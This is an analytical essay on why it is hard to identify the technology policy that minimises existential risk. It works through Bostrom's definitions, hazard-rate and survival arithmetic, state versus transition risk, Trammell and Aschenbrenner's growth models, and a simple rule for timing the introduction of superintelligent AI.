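# Why it is hard to determine which technology policy minimises existential risk

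## The question and the concepts it needs

Existential risk is the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential for a good future. Technology policy is the laws, budgets, standards and agreements through which governments, companies and research funders influence what people invent and how they use it. Some technologies could raise existential risk, others could lower it, and many could do both. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, is an example. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes it as a route both to new medical treatments and to pathogens worse than any that natural selection produces. To minimise existential risk, a policymaker would have to decide which technologies to speed up, slow down, redirect or forbid, and nobody can yet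 make that decision with confidence.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) keeps the substance of this definition and sorts the outcomes into four classes based on technological maturity, which means the attainment of capabilities close to the maximum feasible.

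- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, for instance in an engineered pandemic that kills everyone.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and fail to recover, or collapse again and again, or simply level off for good.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can afterwards repair, such as a stable worldwide tyranny.
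- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later developments destroy those prospects for ever.

An existential catastrophe is the event itself, in any of the four forms.

Stopping invention for good would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would stagnate permanently and never reach technological maturity. Technology policy therefore can't avoid existential catastrophe by ending invention, even if inventions endanger humanity. Bostrom drew this conclusion himself in 2002: "Without technology, our chances of avoiding existential risks would therefore be nil."

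That conclusion is true by definition, and someone content with a comfortable plateau at today's living standards may find it unsatisfying. It rests on the judgement that losing a much better future belongs in the same category as extinction. Another argument against stopping doesn't need this judgement, because it says only that a halted world would continue to face its existing dangers year after year. The strength of that argument depends on arithmetic given below. Bostrom's definition is not an argument against a pause, a temporary halt to advancing a technology, because the stagnation he lists is permanent. The argument from existing dangers does apply to a pause, but with less force than to a permanent halt, because a pause prolongs exposure to those dangers only for a limited time.

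Risk in this sense also depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people who had to decide could not be sure. So the policy that minimises existential risk is the one that looks best on the available evidence, which may be poor.

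### What policy can change

Policy can change the overall speed of technological progress through measures such as research budgets, taxes and education. It can also act more selectively, changing the direction of progress by influencing which fields get money and people. In biotechnology, for example, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delay the development of biological weapons for as long as possible.

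The order in which technologies arrive can also matter, even if every feasible technology comes eventually. Bostrom's example is nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves. He thought a destructive version would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, and he wanted the defence in place before many independent powers had the weapon. He called the general strategy of delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing those that lower it "differential technological development", now usually called "differential technology development".

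Access means who can get hold of a technology or the knowledge behind it. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers, while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work in the open literature. Policy can also set the conditions of use for people who already have access. The Future of Humanity Institute suggested compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents for laboratories in dangerous fields, a channel for scientists to report safety concerns anonymously, and a safety culture like that of the nuclear industry.

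A ban is the most extreme way to restrict access to a technology, and it works only to the extent that someone can enforce it. Bostrom observed that imperfect enforcement may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that can live in the natural environment. He also thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. He therefore put his hopes in influencing the rate and sequence of development. The best policy in theory may be one that nobody can carry out.

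### What "optimal" means here

In this report, the optimal policy is the feasible one with the highest probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom proposed much the same aim, which he called maxipok, as a rule of thumb for moral action. Economists usually use "optimal" for the policy with the highest expected welfare, which weighs safety against income, health and everything else that people want.

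Maximising welfare and minimising existential risk can call for very different policies. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants to maximise welfare and must decide how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for faster economic growth from artificial intelligence (AI). The answer depends on a number, θ, that measures both aversion to risk and how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If θ is above one, there is a limit to how much welfare extra consumption can add, so the planner accepts very little risk however large the boost to growth. If θ is one or below, the planner accepts much more risk, and the amount depends more strongly on how much growth the AI would bring. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would not need θ, because growth would matter to them only if it changed the odds of survival.

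There is a similar gap when the benefit is better health. The Stanford economist Chad Jones, as summarised in the newsletter essay *AI acceleration*, concludes that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might reasonably accept more risk if AI could lengthen their lives. A policymaker who aims only to minimise existential risk cannot accept more of it in exchange for longer lives. This narrower aim avoids the need to decide how much consumption or longevity is worth, but somebody still has to make a value judgement about which futures are flawed enough to count as catastrophes.

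### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, written H, is the hazard rate added up over time. The probability of surviving the whole period is then

S = e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner build their analysis on this formula, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set it out. H is a running total and not itself a probability, so it can exceed one.

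Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate stays at 0.2 percent a year for a hundred years. Then H is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the probability of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent, so the chance of a catastrophe within the century is about 18 percent. This is slightly less than the 20 percent we get by adding up the annual rates, because that sum also counts the risk in years after a catastrophe has already happened.

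If the hazard rate stays at 0.2 percent a year for a thousand years, H is 2 and the survival probability is under 14 percent. If it stays there for ever, the survival probability shrinks towards zero. If the rate instead starts at 0.2 percent and halves every fifty years, H never passes about 0.14, and humanity has roughly an 87 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. So for humanity to have a long future, even a small hazard rate has to fall fast enough that H stays finite.

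The second argument against stopping rests on this arithmetic. If the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, it stays constant when technology stagnates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that permanent stagnation gives a long-run survival probability of zero. *Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's earlier essay for general readers in Works in Progress, argues that a world that stopped growing now would be stuck at its present high level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe eventually destroyed it.

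How long "eventually" takes depends on the annual risk. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 350 years, which is soon by historical standards. A halted civilisation that faced only natural dangers would be much safer. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, which puts the chance of such an impact in a thousand years at about 0.2 percent. He thinks extinction would probably take a larger body. Stopping is dangerous on any human timescale only if the world stops at a dangerous level, and nobody has measured how dangerous the present level is.

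### State risk and transition risk

The calculation so far assumes that danger accrues with time, which is true of only some dangers. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, points out that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody learns to deflect it. Transition risk, which many writers call "step risk", is the risk people incur by taking a particular technological step. The distinction appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

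The usual example of transition risk is the creation of the first artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans in all areas. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), cumulative risk rises slowly over time, jumps when such a system is created, and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the system can prevent all later ones. Delaying its creation lets state risk keep accumulating and leaves humanity exposed to other risky transitions that may come first.

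State risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the danger of a step does not usually depend on how long it takes, so the best speed has to be judged case by case. In the version of their model that covers transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the hazard rate to zero when technology does not advance, because no one is running dangerous virology experiments or switching on untested AI. A complete halt would therefore eliminate transition risk but leave state risk unchanged. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticise a growing literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe, an assumption that is false if any risky technology already exists.

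One technology can pose both state and transition risks. The first atomic test was a transition risk, given what its builders knew, and it was over in moments. The arsenals that followed are a state risk, because each year they stand ready brings another chance of war. The EA Forum entry concludes that most existential risk lies in transitions, because state risks tend to be natural, transition risks tend to be man-made, and man-made risks make up most of the total. Nuclear arsenals weaken this argument because they are a man-made state risk.

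Weighing state risk against transition risk is a matter of judgement. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of building it. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei that appeals to the "Great Filter", the idea that because astronomers see no civilisations elsewhere, some extremely improbable step must lie between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space. If that step is still ahead of us, ordinary technological life may be more dangerous than it feels.

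### The rocket and the safe path

Bostrom's 2013 paper connects these ideas by comparing humanity to a rocket that has left its launch pad but has not reached space. A rocket is in a stable condition on the pad or drifting in space, but not in mid-air. Throttling back to hover might look prudent and sustainable, but the rocket would still come down when its fuel ran out. Its better chance may be to burn fuel faster for a while and get clear of the Earth. Bostrom argues that humanity's trajectory should be sustainable, and that a sustainable trajectory may pass through conditions in which nobody could safely stay.

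A rocket can explode under thrust or fly fast in the wrong direction, so the analogy is not an argument for speed. A diagram in the same paper has three axes: technology, insight into how to use it, and coordination among the world's actors. The ideal region has a great deal of all three, but Bostrom remarks that this does not mean more of any one is always an improvement from where humanity stands now. More technology without the coordination to control it could be worse than less technology. Better coordination might also do harm at the wrong moment, if it allowed the world to settle on a permanent halt. There may be a path to the ideal region that is safe only if the three grow in some particular proportion, which the diagram does not specify. Bostrom says that the problem of how to minimise existential risk has no known solution.

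Several difficulties make it hard to determine which technology policy minimises existential risk. Researchers disagree about whether faster progress overall raises or lowers total risk, because it shortens exposure to some dangers but brings others forward. The conflict is sharper for any single technology that is dangerous in itself but would reduce other risks. The answer also depends on what people value, especially how much they care about those who may never be born. The probabilities needed for any calculation are deeply uncertain. Many technologies are hard to classify as dangerous or protective, so even a policymaker with good estimates might not know what to promote. Rules tend to be made before anyone understands a danger or after the technology has become entrenched. When one developer or state holds back, others respond, but not always by holding back too. Restriction can create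 existential risk of its own, which is troubling if, as Bostrom suggested, invention is like drawing balls from an urn that may contain one fatal to civilisation. And if nobody can calculate the best policy, people still have to choose one, and they disagree about the rule for choosing.

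## Whether faster progress overall raises or lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress across the board tends to lower the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Many people who worry about existential risk would instead like technological progress to slow down, because it produced nuclear weapons and may produce something worse. The December 2024 version of the paper starts with a very simple model, then adds policy and transition risk. The effect of faster progress on total risk changes with these additions, so the answer depends heavily on which model resembles the world.

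### Danger that depends only on the level of technology

In the simplest model the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, A, and on nothing else. Each level brings its own mixture of dangers and protections, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens together with vaccines and fast detection of new diseases. The hazard rate that results is δ(A). Technology advances for ever, and nobody can influence the hazard except by changing how fast it advances. Cumulative risk is then

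H = ∫ δ(A) dt

added up over all future time. Technology passes through every level exactly once, so we can add up the same total level by level instead. The time the world spends near any level is one divided by the speed of progress there, written Ȧ, which gives

H = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

added up over all levels from today's upwards. Speed appears only in the denominator. If the world goes through some range of levels twice as fast, it spends half as long there and runs half the risk.

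This holds even if the acceleration carries the world into greater danger. Suppose humanity must pass through three fifty-year stages, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05 percent a year in that order, and the world is safe afterwards. H is 50 × (0.001 + 0.005 + 0.0005) = 0.325, so the probability of survival is about 72 percent.

If progress goes twice as fast during the opening stage only, the dangerous middle stage begins after 25 years instead of 50, and the chance of surviving to year 50 drops from 95 percent to 86. But the probability of surviving all three stages rises to 74 percent, because the world skips 25 years of the opening stage and the middle stage is no longer than before. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the apparent harm in the first 50 years as an illusion, though they add that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow technology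 down.

The result depends on H being finite. If H is infinite, catastrophe is already certain, but a temporary acceleration can still make it happen sooner. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)*, nobody mitigates the risk from AI and the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to the hazard rate every year. If the hazard rate starts at zero, doubling the growth rate shortens the expected time to extinction by about 29 percent. That would matter to almost anyone who cares about more than whether humanity survives for ever.

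A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can sometimes turn an infinite H into a finite one. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A. If A grows as 1 + t, where t is time, the hazard falls too slowly for H to be finite. If A grows as (1 + t)², H is 1 and humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving for ever.

Going back to an earlier state doesn't help in this model either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

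### Safety that comes with time

All this assumes that the level of technology alone determines the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how badly the conclusion can fail without that assumption. In their counterexample the hazard rate is A × x, where x stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as the years go by, however fast technology is moving:

x = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here technology only adds danger, and time reduces it. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and H is finite only when k is below 1. With k = 1/2, H is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14 percent. With k = 3/2, H is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

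The reason is that any given level of technology is more dangerous if the world reaches it sooner. On the slow path, A reaches 16 at time 255, when x has become tiny, and the hazard rate is about 0.0002. On the fast path, A reaches 16 a little after time 5, and the hazard rate is about 0.4. The world spends less time near that level on the fast path, but the difference is far too small to offset the higher hazard rate.

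The formula is artificial, but many real protections seem to need time to develop, such as treaties, habits of caution in laboratories, and experience with small accidents. Safety research may be another. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. The safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. If that knowledge didn't grow, slowing down would only do harm, because it would add months of state risk without reducing transition risk.

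Slowing down may lower risk if the time is used for safety research. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. It is 8 percent if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path at the original pace, with any spare computing power still going into safety. The 8 percent figure even assumes that safety research is less productive than the scenario's central estimate. But the scenario rests on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. A pause that also stopped safety research would not have this benefit.

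### How wealth could buy safety

In the counterexample, x follows its own course whatever happens to technology. Real governments can respond to new dangers, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner next add a planner who does so. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and the planner chooses what fraction x of it they actually consume. The remainder is the price of safety. It might be spending on pandemic detection, or income that people forgo because a ban keeps a dangerous process off the market. The hazard rate is

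δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, which means that technology always adds danger if policy stays the same. They grant this to show that risk could fall even so. They set β above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns. Their critical assumption is that β is greater than α, so the planner could hold consumption at its present level, devote all further gains from technology to safety, and see the hazard fall. If β were no greater than α, only an endless decline in consumption could prevent a catastrophe, and they regard that as another way of destroying civilisation.

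The planner maximises expected welfare and may care little about the distant future. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, as θ does in *The Economics of p(doom)*. At first people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sacrifices none of it, and the hazard rises with technology. Growth then makes extra consumption matter less and the future more valuable, so people have more to lose in a catastrophe. At some point the planner begins to give up consumption for safety, and eventually the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

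Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. On the best path, the planner balances the benefit of a proportional increase in consumption against the harm of a proportional increase in the hazard. The benefit is C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the harm is the hazard rate times the value of the future. There are three cases.

- If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so the value of the future levels off while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking. The hazard rate has to shrink too. It falls exponentially, H is finite, and humanity may survive indefinitely.
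- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t. This is too slow, and H is infinite.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level and stays there, so catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1. The evidence comes from how people work, save and invest, so using it to infer how a government would value a lower chance of extinction is a large extrapolation.

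They also simulate the model, with γ at 1.5 and a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year today, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate rises for about 25 years and then falls, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead along the path would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. This gain is in the direction they predict, but it is small for ten years of the whole world's progress. Cutting the hazard rate by a tenth at every date would add nearly three points. They chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

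Merely expecting faster growth also lowers the hazard in this model, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to protect and takes more care now. By contrast, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

In 2020, Aschenbrenner had reached a similar conclusion about growth with a different model. In that model, society divides its researchers between consumption and safety technologies, and faster population growth speeds up both. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the intuition. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but it may lower total risk by making the world rich enough to "pivot" to safety sooner.

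### When the danger lies in the step

Hurrying through dangerous conditions reduces state risk, but its effect on transition risk is less obvious. In a 2016 paper, *Life and Growth*, Chad Jones modelled transition risk as a game of Russian roulette in which each new technology has a small chance of ending civilisation. That chance is the same however quickly people pull the trigger, so cumulative risk depends on the number of pulls and not on speed. Jones's later model of AI treats speed in the same way.

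In the roulette model, a planner who maximises welfare eventually stops growth if γ is above 1. If γ is 2 and each 1 percent of growth carries a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe, a formula derived by Trammell and Aschenbrenner implies that the planner stops when consumption reaches about 100 times the level at which life is barely worth living.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise Jones's model by making the hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where ζ describes how the danger responds to speed. Adding up the risk by level of technology again, and leaving policy aside, each level contributes in proportion to

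Ȧ^(ζ−1)

If ζ is 1, the speed of progress does not affect total risk, as in Jones. If ζ is below 1, running several experiments at once is less dangerous than running them one after another, so faster progress lowers total risk. If ζ is above 1, which might happen if people in a hurry had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, faster progress raises total risk.

Jones's conclusion that the planner should stop progress depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ is higher, the planner always prefers very slow progress to none, because slow enough progress carries almost no risk.

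Once the planner has started to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration raises transition risk only if ζ is greater than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. More danger at one time gives the planner more reason to spend on safety, and that spending reduces the risk from every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect. The formula fits a measure such as monitoring sewage for new pathogens, which covers all laboratories at once, but not protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. In their simulation, the planner does not start making sacrifices for about 25 years, and until then the threshold is 1.

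In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which growth rate minimises cumulative risk and conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They also describe the case where progress can be too fast, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1), the safest growth rate may be finite, but it remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

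The safest growth rate may be positive but still well below the present one, in which case slowing down somewhat would make the world safer. 2PM, a business newsletter, concludes that waiting never removes risk and that people have to outrun it, but this doesn't follow.

### The three stages again

To compare these forces, we can add transition risk to the three stages. Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe when it enters the middle stage and another 10 percent when it enters the last. The probability of survival falls from 72 percent to 0.723 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 58.5 percent. The table gives the results for different speeds. The last column repeats the calculation with the hazard rate in each stage cut to a tenth.

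| Speed of progress | Risk at each transition | Survival | Survival with a tenth of the state risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 58.5% | 78.4% |
| Twice as fast | 10% | 68.9% | 79.7% |
| Twice as fast | 20% | 54.4% | 63.0% |
| Half as fast | 5% | 47.1% | 84.6% |

With the original hazard rates, doubling the speed is worthwhile as long as the risk at each transition stays below about 17 percent. Going at half speed is a bad idea even if extra care eliminates the transition risks, because the longer exposure alone would bring the chance of survival down to 52 percent. With a tenth of the state risk, caution is much the better policy. Going faster then raises the chance of survival by about one percentage point if the transition risks stay the same, and lowers it by about fifteen if they double.

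There may also be a best speed in between. Suppose that each transition's contribution to H rises in proportion to speed, which corresponds to a ζ of 2. With the original hazard rates, the safest speed is about a quarter faster than the original speed. With a tenth of the state risk, it is about two-fifths of the original speed. Two people who accept the same model and agree about the transitions could therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. If Bostrom is right that waiting without advanced AI carries little risk compared with building it, the world is closer to the last column.

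A complete halt looks safer than going ahead for centuries, which is longer than almost any government plans for. If humanity stopped in the opening stage, it would avoid both transitions and face a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year. Its chance of surviving the next 150 years would be 86 percent, compared with 58.5 percent if it went ahead. The halt becomes the worse choice only after about 535 years, when the chance of having survived it drops below 58.5 percent and keeps falling.

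### Whether the danger is temporary

The argument that faster progress lowers total risk by bringing safety sooner assumes that the danger will eventually fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the idea that humanity is passing through a dangerous period that it might survive and leave behind. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have explored what this idea would mean for people who care about the distant future.

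The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that people who rely on this idea have mostly asserted it without defending it. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, it may seem naive to expect the trend to reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their simplest model gives no reason to expect a reversal. On that model alone, they write, anyone who accelerates progress to reduce risk does so "on the blind hope" that the trend eventually turns. The wealth effect is meant to provide a reason to expect that it will.

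According to the forum post *Summary*, Thorstad thinks this is the best argument for a time of perils. He objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Consuming less makes a society safer only if consumption is what endangers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. In that model the hazard rises directly with technology, which answers the objection as stated.

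Its substance seems to survive in the assumption that β is greater than α. That assumption guarantees that a rich enough society can protect itself from whatever danger its technology creates by spending on safety. This is plausible for pandemics, where money pays for detection, vaccines and protective equipment. It is less plausible if the danger lies in knowledge that a small group could use cheaply, since other people's spending on safety might not stop that group. Past data can't show the long-run relation between α and β, because the relevant technologies don't exist yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate β from published guesses about what safety spending would achieve today, and get at least 87. They say that this doesn't show whether β is constant, and the argument for long-term survival depends on what safety will cost in a far more advanced world.

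Ord has raised a related difficulty, that the value of advancing progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. If some outside event will end humanity on a fixed date, faster progress gives people more good years before then. If the end comes when technology reaches a certain level, faster progress also makes the end come sooner and may have no benefit. In the simplest model above, the first case corresponds to a danger that accrues with time, and the second to one that arises at a particular level of technology. People know very little about which is closer to the truth.

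### Whether governments would respond

The wealth effect lowers risk only if somebody acts on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who sets policy optimally for the whole world, and they acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. They also make clear that they are not arguing against regulation. In the model with policy, faster progress reduces risk partly because it brings severe regulation sooner.

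Some evidence suggests that present policy is far from optimal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that well-targeted spending of 400 billion dollars over a decade would reduce that decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. That spending is about 0.06 percent of world consumption over the decade, and it would remove about a twentieth of the risk. Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments spend much too little even by conventional standards, without any special concern for the distant future. The risk estimate is an educated guess, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, but the spending would still look cheap if the true risk were several times lower.

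Growing richer may not correct this. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quotes Shulman's objection that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however much their citizens already consume. A rich country with a dangerous rival may be no freer to be careful than a poor one, and the model leaves out this pressure because its planner has no rivals.

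Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that slower progress would reduce cumulative risk only if a policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growth. This describes the state-risk model fairly, but it makes the case for slowing down sound harder to establish than it is. Slowing down might reduce risk even with a sensible government if haste makes transitions more dangerous or if safety research needs time. Nobody knows whether the present policy failure will last, but it only has to last through the dangerous period to do its damage.

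### Why nobody can speed up everything equally

The mathematical results apply to an acceleration that moves everything affecting the hazard rate along the same path, only faster. No actual policy does this. A larger science budget helps the fields that win the grants, and a tax cut helps the firms that pay the tax. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results don't cover a policy that brings forward risky technologies but not protective ones.

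In the three-stage example, suppose that the dangerous middle stage ends in year 100 because a protective technology arrives then, and that a policy doubles the speed of everything else during the opening stage. The dangerous stage then begins in year 25 but still ends in year 100, so it lasts 75 years instead of 50. With the original hazard rates and a 10 percent risk at each transition, survival drops from 58.5 percent to 53 percent. If the policy instead brought only the protective technology forward by 25 years, the dangerous stage would last 25 years and survival would rise to 66 percent. That is nearly as good as doubling the speed of everything without making the transitions riskier, and it would require far less new technology.

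## When to introduce a technology that is dangerous but would reduce other risks

Bringing a protective technology forward is an easy decision if the technology itself is safe. Superintelligent AI is the standard hard case, because creating it carries a large transition risk but success might end most other dangers. While humanity waits, it remains exposed to background risk, the existential risk per year from everything except the technology itself. But waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer. There should therefore be a best time to introduce it, which we can calculate under simple assumptions.

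### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose the background risk is a constant hazard rate b, and that introducing the technology today would cause an existential catastrophe with probability p₀. Safety research lowers this transition risk at a steady proportional rate r, so that after t years it is

p = p₀ × e^(−rt)

If the introduction goes well, the technology ends the background risk for good. To survive, humanity has to get through t years of waiting and then through the introduction itself, so the probability of survival is

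S = e^(−bt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

A little more waiting shrinks the chance of reaching the introduction at the proportional rate b. It also raises the chance that the introduction succeeds, at the proportional rate rp/(1 − p). These two effects balance when

p = b/(b + r)

Waiting pays as long as the remaining transition risk is above this level. The best wait is therefore

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀(b + r)/b)

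or no wait at all if p₀ is already at or below b/(b + r).

The table gives results for an initial transition risk of 20 percent. Introducing the technology at once would mean an 80 percent chance of survival in every case.

| Background risk per year | Rate of safety progress per year | Transition risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait | Survival with the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
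| 0.2% | 10% | 2.0% | 23 years | 93.6% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 9.1% | 39 years | 84.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 66.7% | None | 80.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting barely reduces the transition risk. If that risk falls by 0.1 percent of its value each year, a 39-year delay would reduce it only from 20 percent to 19, and the background risk over those years would cut the chance of survival to about 75 percent. With a background risk of 0.2 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the transition risk falls by more than 0.8 percent of its value each year.

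If progress is very fast, the wait is short. At a rate of 100 percent a year, the transition risk drops to 0.2 percent in under five years, and waiting longer would gain little. The longest wait for these values of b and p₀ is about 40 years, when r is about 2.3 percent. So two people may both recommend introducing the technology soon even though one thinks safety research is very effective and the other thinks it hardly works.

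Mistakes about r and b can lower the probability of survival by very different amounts. If safety progress is 10 percent a year but a planner believes it is 2 percent and waits 39 years, the probability of survival is 92 percent instead of 94. If the planner is right about safety progress but wrong about the background risk, which is actually 1 percent, waiting 23 years gives a 78 percent probability of survival, which is worse than not waiting at all.

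### What the rule leaves out

A short delay is worthwhile if the chance of a successful introduction is growing at a faster proportional rate than b. This holds whatever path transition risk follows, and assuming a steady proportional fall only simplifies the algebra. Gan traces the idea of weighing added safety against exposure during the delay to Damon Binder's 2021 model of AI deployment and Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

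The comparison applies only to short delays. If researchers can't learn much until they have prototypes to study, the transition risk might stay flat for years and then fall quickly. Waiting one more year would then look useless, even though waiting ten might be well worthwhile. But even if delay eventually eliminated the whole 20 percent risk, waiting more than 112 years would do more harm than good at a background risk of 0.2 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, the limit is 22 years.

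The best time to introduce the technology also depends on whose survival counts. Suppose humanity's background risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety work cuts the transition risk by 10 percent a year. Humanity is safest if it waits until the transition risk is down to about 1 percent. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in war, and cares mainly about avoiding that, would go ahead when the transition risk was still 9 percent.

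The rule implies that if the background risk never falls and safety research makes no progress, humanity should take even a 90 percent transition risk, because the alternative is certain catastrophe in the long run. This assumes that nothing else can reduce the background risk. If arms control or better pandemic defences could reduce some of it, the gamble would be much less attractive. By the same reasoning, b should include only the risks that the technology would remove.

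### An attempt to put in numbers for AI

Nick Beckstead tried a calculation of this kind in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), a post meant to help the Open Philanthropy Project decide which sciences to fund. He took his numbers from a survey at an Oxford conference, which Sandberg and Bostrom report in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). Participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Their median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI, 5 percent from nanotechnology weapons, and 19 percent from any cause.

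Beckstead spread the 14 percentage points of risk that did not come from AI evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.165 points a year. He assumed that safe AI would reduce these other risks to almost nothing, so each year by which AI arrived earlier would remove 0.165 points. Bringing AI forward by one year would leave total risk unchanged if it raised the risk from AI by about 3.3 percent of its value, from 5 percent to a little under 5.2 percent. For five years, the corresponding increase is about 16 percent.

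He did not estimate how much hurrying would raise the risk, because he could not think of a simple and reasonable way to model it. As an illustration, he supposed that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. That reduction averages 0.125 points a year, less than 0.165, so faster progress would make the world safer.

The illustration's conclusion depends on differences that nobody could detect in advance. If 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk, the risk would fall by an average of 0.167 percentage points a year and the conclusion would reverse. It also reverses if halving the risk still takes 20 years but the risk falls by the same proportion each year, because the first year of delay then removes 0.170 percentage points.

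The relative size of the risks makes a larger difference. If AI were ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, a 0.12 percent increase in its risk would cancel the benefit of a year's acceleration, whereas it would take an increase of nearly 12 percent if AI were a tenth as dangerous as everything else. Beckstead concluded that the net effect of faster AI progress was unclear.

He had little confidence in the survey, and he suspected that people who attend such conferences are unusually worried about catastrophe. He also pointed out that the 5 percent estimate for AI presumably already includes a guess about when AI will arrive and how well prepared the world will be. This makes it hard to know how to adjust the estimate when the arrival date in the model changes.

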